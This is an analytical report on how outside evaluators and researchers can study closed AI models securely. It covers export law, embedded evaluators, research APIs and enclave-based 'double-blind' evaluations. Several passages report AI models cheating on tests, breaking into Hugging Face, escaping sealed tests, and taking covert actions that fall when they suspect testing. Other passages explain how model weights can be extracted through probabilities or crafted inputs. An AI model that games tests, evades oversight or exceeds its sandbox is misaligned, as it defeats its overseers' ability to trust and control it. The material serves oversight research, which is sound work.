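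The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, relies more on controlling the environment in which data is analysed. Most of its research rules will apply from March 2029. Researchers with a permit will have to analyse personal health records in a secure processing environment, much like a British trusted research environment, and will be able to download only non-personal results. A researcher in Portugal could therefore use Finnish records without going to Finland. Applicants from outside the EU must also, broadly, come from a country that offers European researchers comparable access.

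A country ban is crude but easy to apply. It makes most sense where a service lets users export whatever they like, as UK Biobank's platform did. If the service checks every output, a ban mainly prevents a foreign government from seeing records on the screen. That can justify a ban for genetic data on identifiable people, but it is a weak reason to bar foreign economists from using a farm survey. Britain's 2026 guidance on genomic data seems to leave this judgement to the organisation that holds the data.

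### Remote use under American export law

A similar question arises when an American company keeps a model's weights on its own servers and a researcher abroad works on them remotely. The answer depends partly on whether the researcher only uses the model or can also read its weights.

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology, including technical information. These controls have not generally covered remote access that involves no export of a controlled item, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced AI chips could therefore rent them in a data centre in Southeast Asia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance in which BIS reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting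 any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

On this reasoning, someone who sends a question to a model and receives an answer has used a service. White-box access is less clear. Freshfields warned that remote access to controlled technology can count as an export to the user's country. The regulations also treat a foreign person's inspection of an item as a release of technology if it reveals the technology to her. A researcher who could display all the weights might therefore receive an export even if she could not download them. Seeing a few thousand weights out of hundreds of billions is unlikely to reveal the model, but a cautious company would probably ask its lawyers before allowing it.

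Even if her access is an export, she needs a licence only if the rules require one for that item, user or destination. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exports of advanced chips worldwide. The rule also created a category, ECCN 4E091, for unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that only the largest models would reach.

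The weight controls never had much practical effect. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule formally remained in place, which left companies unsure about some of its provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explained that the new rule removed the category for weights and a related provision that extended American control to some weights produced abroad.

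American export law therefore no longer has a category specifically for advanced model weights. Broader restrictions still apply to sanctioned countries, listed organisations and military uses, and Freshfields noted that Americans who support certain activities may need a licence from BIS or the Treasury. These restrictions would probably not be an obstacle for a researcher at a university in Canada or Germany.

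### The November 2026 rule on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its controls on remote computing while removing those on weights. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to certain foreign-based companies. The requirement applies if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. In its announcement, BIS said the aim was to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions.

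The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power, or about 760 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. It applies to the total across all of a data centre's covered customers, and across linked data centres that operate as one. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to covered customers have 90 days to get a licence.

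The rule still regulates remote access through controls on the hardware. A change in who uses the chips can count as a transfer that needs a licence, though BIS has not declared every remote session an export. WilmerHale questioned whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this, since the bureau had asked Congress for new powers over remote access.

Outside researchers who study model weights will seldom come near the threshold. A team that used 16 H100s would reach about 2 per cent of it, although a data centre would have to add that to what its other covered customers use. If the chips were in the United States, the rule would probably not apply, because nobody would have exported them. But according to Holland & Knight, the rule can also apply when a permitted customer uses the data centre to provide AI models to a covered company. A developer that hosts its model abroad would therefore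 need to know who the researchers work for as well as how much computing power they use.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the powers it had asked for by adding remote access to the activities that the bureau can regulate. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version had stalled in the Senate. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a companion bill in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

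According to Freshfields, the bill defines remote access as a foreign person using a network connection to reach an item under American jurisdiction from somewhere other than where the item is. This definition closely matches a remote desktop session and would remove most of the doubt about whether BIS can regulate one. BIS would have to decide in later regulations which items and countries would need a licence, because the bill does not list them.

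The Remote Access Security Act had still not cleared the Senate in mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence legislation, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips. But the definition is broad enough that BIS could probably also require licences for remote work on model weights, even when the researcher can neither download the weights nor see them. American law would then be stricter about remote access to weights than the GDPR is about personal data, since the GDPR does not count it as a transfer when an employee opens her employer's database from abroad. A developer could still admit foreign researchers,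 but it might need a licence for each country, and inviting them to a safe room in the United States might be simpler.

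## Evaluators working on AI companies' premises

No AI company is known to run a safe room where outsiders can study a closed model's weights. The closest arrangement began in October 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave six outside evaluators company laptops, office space and access to many of its internal systems. Before then, outside evaluators generally tested closed models by connecting to the developer's servers.

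### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to its summary of the work (METR, 2026), METR could question the final model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. It could also question a "railfree" version, which presumably lacked the usual safeguards, and read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a set-up guide and answered a questionnaire. This is still black-box access, because METR saw only text the model had produced.

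METR had similar access to other companies' models earlier that year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. Evaluators also work from confidential documents. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to review (METR, 2026).

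OpenAI said in survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as near-final versions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also had early access to test o3's capabilities, including cyber and chemical ones.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a developer saves during training, but the assessors probably sent questions to the checkpoints without receiving the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes checkpoints as a form of black-box access, in which evaluators sample answers from earlier versions of a model. It also reports that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. There seems to be no public record since then of a developer giving an evaluator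 its weights.

### Why evaluators want to see more

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With grey-box access to the model's word probabilities, she can calculate the chance of that answer directly if she knows which answer to look for.

Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that specialises in detecting deception by AI models, describes an experiment it ran with OpenAI to measure how often o3 took covert actions. When the researchers removed reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Evaluators with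 ordinary black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning in this way.

Evaluators who read only a model's written reasoning can miss signs that it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken suspicion 6.5 per cent of the time, while the model wrote down such a suspicion only 0.8 per cent of the time. Outsiders would need the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, to repeat this check.

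None of this obviously requires evaluators to work on the company's premises, since a developer could send them activations over a network while keeping the weights on its own servers. Apollo Research suggested that sensitive tests could take place in "protected and isolated evaluation environments", which could be rooms or remote systems.

The better argument for having evaluators work at the company is that some problems arise before a model is finished. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Apollo Research argued that testing the final version of a model could not have caught such an incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Evaluators would need to examine training runs and monitoring records, and to ask staff what they had noticed. Working on the premises may also let them learn of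 records they would not have known to request from outside.

### Access levels and the EU Code

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code doesn't specify exactly what is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels and matched them to three standards in the Code.

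| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, raw chains of thought and versions with fewer safeguards | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data and details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box, adding word probabilities and retraining on the evaluator's own data | Adds detailed descriptions of the company's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
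| AL3 | White-box, adding full access to activations and to the signals that guide training | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative methods |

Even AL3 doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights, because an evaluator could request calculations on the model and receive the results. Someone with enough results might reconstruct parts of the model, but Charnock and colleagues thought developers could reduce this risk by keeping the weights behind an API or holding the evaluation on site. For confidential documents, they pointed to the supervised reading rooms and escorts that other industries use for auditors.

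The time limit may matter more than the location. Twenty business days is four weeks, but the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can do little to design new ones or investigate a surprising result.

The paper matched the levels to the Code using its own interpretation, and its authors warned that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Apollo Research noted that the Code already calls for a company's in-house evaluators to have access to activations where appropriate. Apollo wanted outside evaluators to get equivalent access unless the company could show that they didn't need it. Under that rule, a developer that used white-box methods in its own tests would usually have to let outsiders use them too.

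### Preferable but not yet feasible

Tlaie and Farrell (March 2025) regarded on-site evaluation as the preferred way to give outsiders deeper access but thought it was not yet feasible, so they focused on making remote evaluation secure.

On-site evaluation has much the same advantages as a statistical safe room, and the company doesn't have to give evaluators access to its systems over the internet. Avoiding remote access matters more for weights than for most survey data. Apollo Research has accepted that companies reasonably fear that an outsider with access to the weights could steal or publish them.

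Someone has to build the safe room, supply enough computing power to run the model and agree on rules with every evaluator. Evaluators have to travel, and their software has to work on the company's machines. A company that expects a one-week visit before each release has little reason to invest in this. The investment makes more sense if evaluators stay for months, as they began to do in late 2026.

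### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Its signatories pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

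Two people told Reuters that in the negotiations that followed, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover.

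The ban on seeing the architecture almost certainly rules out handing over the weights, because a file of weights shows how many layers a model has and how large they are. It is unclear whether METR's staff have to work in the office. Anthropic gave them laptops, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, so the arrangement may be more like working from home on an employer's computer than working in a safe room.

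Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access but similar freedom to publish. Those in the lowest tier will carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo, METR and Transluce, on 16 November. OpenAI's announcement, as described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with researchers among the resources it may provide, depending on the assessment. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly resist their developers. METR will examine the company's largest run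 of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour.

The fourth, Goodfire, will embed researchers to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. This seems to be the closest of these arrangements to white-box access. But Goodfire's reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

He welcomed the agreements but argued that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. That seems right, because OpenAI decides what access each project needs, while METR's staff at Anthropic can look around more freely. But OpenAI's evaluators may see more on some subjects. For example, source code could reveal a model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds.

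### The inspection rooms in the copyright suits

OpenAI's opponents in court have used something much closer to a safe room. In 2024 OpenAI agreed on an inspection protocol with authors who were suing it in San Francisco for using their books. Their representatives could examine training data at OpenAI's office, on a secured computer without an internet connection. They had to show identification and leave phones and other recording devices outside. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

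The protocol shows that a company can open some of its most sensitive material to people it would never have chosen to admit. However, it covered training data, not weights, and reading text takes far less computing power than testing a large model. Unlike embedded evaluators, the lawyers also had a judge who could settle disputes about access.

Even in a lawsuit, visitors depend on the host's machines. The New York Times and other publishers searched training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had set up for their separate lawsuit. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results, apparently by accident. OpenAI disputed this and blamed a change that the publishers had asked it to make to the machines. An evaluator who lost a week's work this way shortly before a model's release might have no time to repeat it.

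### Who checks the findings

The Census Bureau checks researchers' tables to protect the people and firms in the data, and it seldom has much stake in whether the conclusions are flattering. When an AI company checks an evaluator's report, it is protecting its trade secrets, but it also has a stake in the conclusions because the report is about the company. Reuters was told that the information a company most wants to keep secret can also be what someone needs to judge a model's risk.

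Publication terms vary widely. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that for the earlier four-company report, the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control. At OpenAI, Apollo has agreed to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

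This last rule is better than silence, but it gives OpenAI some control over the most useful things evaluators learn on site. For example, an employee's remark that a test was rushed may be true and important even if Apollo has no record to check it against.

Employees also have to be willing to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful and tell evaluators less. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help, although staff may not feel they can speak privately if the interview is arranged on a company laptop.

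Some evidence suggests that evaluators can accept confidential access and still criticise the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This is encouraging, but METR is unusually well known and had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so dropping it would have been awkward for Anthropic. A smaller evaluator that depended on one company's fees would be in a much weaker position.

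Anthropic's standards call for evaluators that don't depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty would not meet.

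### Working on the host's machines

Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. A developer that has seen the questions could train its model to answer them, which would make the test less informative. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore argues that access arrangements must protect evaluators' privacy as well as developers'.

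Working on site makes it harder for evaluators to keep their work secret from the company. If an evaluator runs 200 secret questions on a company laptop, the company can probably record all of them, and she may have to write new ones before testing the next model. According to Reuters, the companies have also discussed having employees watch embedded teams work. An observer might stop someone from copying trade secrets, but would also see which problems the evaluators were investigating.

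The company's machines have a security advantage because the developer can set the limits of its own test environment. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. But the company's premises are not necessarily safer. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI, and Anthropic's models have also got out of supposedly sealed tests.

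### Few places, and walls between them

Embedding evaluators at AI companies requires specialists, who are scarce. METR has six at Anthropic and Apollo will have six at OpenAI. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord took a team of that size, they would need 36 specialists. The companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two of them at once, which would prevent them from sharing a team. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, where Apollo has opened an office. An academic in Europe with teaching duties can't easily spend four months there, and AI companies have no equivalent of Britain's SafePods that would let her work closer to home.

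Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry secrets between them, even if only in memory. According to Clubic, this is why Anthropic withholds its architecture, although it may share details if the need is great enough. METR's embedded team is bound by confidentiality agreements and works separately from the rest of the organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. Apollo Research likewise limits sensitive information to as few people as practical, and bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

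Rules like these matter even more when evaluators work from their own offices. In August 2026, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, the password a program uses to reach a model. The key was for publicly available models, and METR believed no sensitive information had leaked. A key for an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more valuable. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded report, lists stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends among seven main risks of outside access. Laptops issued by the AI company help with both, because the company can monitor them, disable the accounts and take the machines back.

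One of the main benefits of an outside evaluator is that it can compare companies and recognise a problem it has already seen elsewhere. However, the more strictly METR separates its teams, the less its staff at Anthropic can learn from their colleagues at OpenAI.

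## Remote access to weights that stay with their holder

Most researchers can't spend months inside an AI company, so they would have to study a closed model remotely. In early 2023 Meta took the simpler approach of sending its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone soon published the full model, including the weights, on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta couldn't recall those copies, just as UK Biobank couldn't recall data that researchers had already downloaded.

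Later designs keep the weights on servers that the developer controls or trusts. These designs differ mainly in how much access they give researchers to the model's internals.

### A research interface

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) proposed that developers build "research APIs" that would give approved researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Others could describe what a model did but could not explain it, because they knew too little about how the developer had trained it.

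Suppose a researcher suspects that a model is hiding an ability, such as solving a certain type of chemistry problem. She uploads 500 solved problems, and the developer's servers fine-tune a copy of the model, training it further on her examples. She receives the copy's name but not its weights. She then sends the copy 1,000 new problems, and its score rises from 40 to 85 per cent. The figures here are invented. A rise like this would suggest that the model already had the ability, since 500 examples would probably not be enough to teach it.

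Her experiment also shows why Bucknall and Trager asked for other features. She needs the same version of the model to stay available, because she could not compare the two scores if the developer replaced it halfway through. She also needs to know how the fine-tuning worked, because a weak method might fail to bring out a hidden ability. With a "model family", a set of related models of different sizes, she could check whether only the larger ones hide the ability.

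Only text and probabilities leave the developer's servers. The developer can screen the researcher's training examples and log her questions, but it has little reason to check each answer by hand, since it already sends similar answers to the public. Developers have sold some of these features for years, including fine-tuning for certain models, but none seems to offer all of them for its most capable closed model.

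Probabilities can reveal more than they appear to. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and others, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which exploited a model's last step. In that step, the model multiplies a list of internal numbers, *h*, by a matrix of weights, *W*, to get a score for every token, meaning every word or part of a word it could write next:

scores = *W* × *h*

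If *h* contains 4,000 numbers and the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 4,000 independent ways. Someone who collects all the scores for 5,000 different prompts can therefore learn the length of *h*, which is the model's width. They can also work out *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

Width is part of a model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR's embedded staff. A developer can reduce the risk by returning probabilities for only the few most likely tokens and by limiting the number of requests. This slows the attack, but Carlini's team also found ways to carry it out with partial scores. The rest of the model lies behind many more layers and is much harder to recover this way.

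### Running a researcher's code inside the model

A research interface like this shows how a model responds but not what happens inside it. To let researchers study the model's internals, the holder can host the model and run their code on those internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) already does this for open models, whose weights anyone can download. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to build NDIF, which uses DeltaAI, a computer cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

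These models are hosted because of their size, not to keep their weights secret. The largest one listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and is too big for most university departments to run.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Llama recognises tests without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with its Mythos Preview model. She writes 100 prompts that look like tests and 100 that look like ordinary requests. Her experiment then goes through these steps, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe in general terms:

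1. She writes a short Python program with NNsight, a free software package. It names the model, the layer she wants to observe and the values she wants to keep.
2. NNsight turns the program into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points in the model's computation where each belongs.
3. Her computer sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded across many processors.
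4. NDIF runs her prompts through the model and carries out her operations at the chosen points.
5. She gets back only the values she marked for saving.

If she saves one layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, she receives 16,384 numbers per prompt, or about 6.6 megabytes in total. She uses her own laptop to look for a pattern that separates the two groups. She can then send a second job that adds this pattern to the model's activations during an ordinary request. If the model starts behaving as it does in a test, the pattern probably affects its behaviour and is not just a side effect.

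NDIF is a remote job system like OpenSAFELY, but researchers can request raw internal values. The published descriptions of NDIF do not mention anyone checking results before they are released, and there is little reason to check them when the model is open. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues even list the model's parameters among what researchers can access.

A developer could not protect a closed model's weights just by blocking direct requests for them. Much of a model's computation consists of multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. If the researcher can replace *x* with a list that has a 1 in the first position and zeros everywhere else, the result is the first column of *W*. By moving the 1 through every position, she can copy the whole matrix. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 such inputs would reveal about 268 million weights in a single square matrix.

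Restricting her to adding something to *x* would not solve this, because she could run the model with and without the addition and subtract one result from the other. A safer service could return the model's final answer or a summary, such as how often its behaviour changed, instead of raw values from the point where she made the change. This would rule out some legitimate experiments, but probably not the one on recognising tests.

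NDIF describes its software as a way to probe a large model "without taking custody of the weights". Outside researchers need this kind of access to closed models, but no public service seems to offer it. NDIF has done much of the engineering such a service would need, though it has not had to control what information leaves the system.

Even NDIF, a public research service that hosts open models, may also restrict who can use it. According to lmprobe's *Remote Execution*, the documentation for a separate tool that connects to NDIF, the service currently admits only users based in the United States.

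### The glass-box proposal

The deeper designs put the model in a confidential computing enclave. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, used the term "de facto white-box" for access in which an evaluator can run white-box tests without holding the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes a "glass-box" version with three main parts:

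- an enclave, in which the model runs
- an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, which gives the evaluator useful internal signals but not the raw weights
- an egress pipeline, which controls what leaves and limits how much anyone could extract

Suppose a developer says it has removed dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and an evaluator wants to know whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only learned to refuse. Under a design like this, the developer would load the weights into the enclave, and both sides would check which software was running. The evaluator would send 1,000 questions through the interface and request activations from every layer. A simple classifier inside the enclave would then predict the correct answers from those activations. If its predictions were accurate on questions the model refused to answer, the model would probably still have the knowledge.

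The evaluator would need to export only the results, not the activations. The results could be one percentage for each layer, perhaps 100 numbers in all, and the egress pipeline could check them against rules both sides had agreed in advance. Judging whether 100 percentages are safe to release is much easier than judging a file of millions of activations.

The proposal describes the enclave hardware as ready for production use, but someone still has to build and test the interface. It also gives three ways to host the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties, and suggests starting with a small pilot facility.

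The Brussels think tank Pour Demain has tested part of a similar design on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. It ran the model in an enclave on eight Nvidia H200 processors, using a UK AI Security Institute tool that copies out activations as each layer runs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, reported that the enclave slowed this work by 33 to 38 per cent and concluded that the method worked well enough. They wrote for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave.

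The full slowdown is greater, because that comparison leaves out the delay from the tool itself. To copy activations, the tool has to turn off a shortcut that lets the processor repeat hundreds of operations from one instruction. In one set of McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds, a run with the tool took 1.567 seconds, and a run with the tool inside an enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as the ordinary run. An evaluator with four weeks could probably accept this delay, but one with less than a week, like those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, might have to drop some tests. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better version of the tool could keep the shortcut for most of the model.

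### How an enclave convinces both sides

An enclave depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into a chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that runs the data centre cannot read it. The chip also calculates a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that only a genuine chip could have. An outsider can compare this fingerprint with the one she expects and refuse to send data if they differ.

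A matching fingerprint is useful only if the evaluator knows what the software does. This is a problem when the developer's code for running the model is a trade secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Double Blind Evals* that each side could hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The evaluator would then know that the hidden code could not send out her questions, even though she could not read the code.

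*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud that runs an audit inside an enclave and publishes the signed result in a public registry. A user who took no part in the audit could then check that she is using the model the auditor tested.

### The Gemini pilot

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI institute tried a small enclave evaluation of GPT-2, an old open model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The model and the data were both public, so neither side risked revealing a secret. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). It used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's smaller closed models.

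One evaluator was AVERI, an American non-profit that works on AI auditing. It used prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google sent the weights into an enclave on its own cloud, and AVERI sent its prompts encrypted. Under the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, code runs only after both sides approve it. The party that starts the enclave can also turn it off but has no other special powers.

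The model answered the prompts inside the enclave, then AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff assessed them. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software coordinating the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the prompts or the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a similar test with its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore.

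The enclave partly solves the problem that embedded evaluators have with company laptops, which may record their secret questions. But the evaluators who used the enclave saw only prompts and answers, the same black-box access they could have had through an ordinary API.

Trask and colleagues also acknowledged some weaknesses in the evaluators' protection. Google could not replace all its proprietary code with functions from the approved list, so the evaluators could not inspect everything, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders could not independently rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own service signed and verified the report identifying the running software.

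An enclave should be secure unless the data centre operator and the chip maker work together against the user. In this pilot, Google ran the data centre and also owned the model the evaluators were testing. Intel's and Nvidia's hardware was still meant to keep the evaluators' prompts from Google, but they had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. A cloud run by another company would give evaluators more independence, but Google would have to send its weights outside its own infrastructure, which this pilot did not test.

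ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warned in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that confidential computing has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, though it still considered the technology a useful extra layer of defence. Treating it as an extra layer seems sensible for model weights too, because a developer that relied on an enclave alone could lose a model through one flaw in a chip.

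The pilot used a single processor, whereas the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters, but they regard legal agreements and code review, rather than computing speed, as the main bottleneck. Similarly, when statistical services offered remote access, researchers no longer had to travel but still had to complete the paperwork.

A test of the model's internals would also need a way to check outputs before the evaluator receives them. Google could skip this in the pilot because the answers AVERI received were a few pages of text, which reveal almost nothing about the weights. Google would want to check a file of activations, but reading it might reveal what the evaluator was looking for. An automatic check inside the enclave, approved by both sides beforehand, could protect both. The egress pipeline that runs this check is therefore probably the most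 important part of the glass-box design, but nobody has yet shown that one works on a closed model.

### Which kinds of access carry most risk

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to work out how developers could give outsiders access securely. Its May 2026 report, by Hurel and colleagues, drew on three online workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. The report's matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. These are some of its ratings:

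| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

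Hurel and colleagues concluded that write access, the ability to change a model's internals, carries the most risk. It could let someone remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Read access poses a greater risk of theft, since someone who can read all the weights can copy them.

The report counts fine-tuning as write access, which groups a fairly ordinary feature of a research interface with editing the weights directly, although the two can carry very different risks. If the developer fine-tunes a separate copy for each researcher and deletes it afterwards, the researcher can't plant anything in the model that the public uses. She could still train her copy to give dangerous answers, so the developer would have to control who can use it and for how long.

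The experts' ratings are judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are theoretical, and many of the report's examples, such as the stolen logins for a sales chatbot, do not involve evaluators. Hurel and colleagues name asking questions and seeing test results as the lowest-risk kinds of access overall, although each has one "high" rating and access to a model's settings has none. The matrix is therefore more useful as a checklist for planning a particular project than as a ranking.

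The report recommends many controls that would be familiar to staff at a statistical office. Developers should give evaluators only the access that a test requires, use two-factor login, record sessions and have accounts expire automatically. Contracts should require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data when they finish. For access to weights, the report recommends enclaves and environments that do not allow exports. It also suggests tools that scan outgoing data for sensitive content, which are the closest equivalent to output checking.

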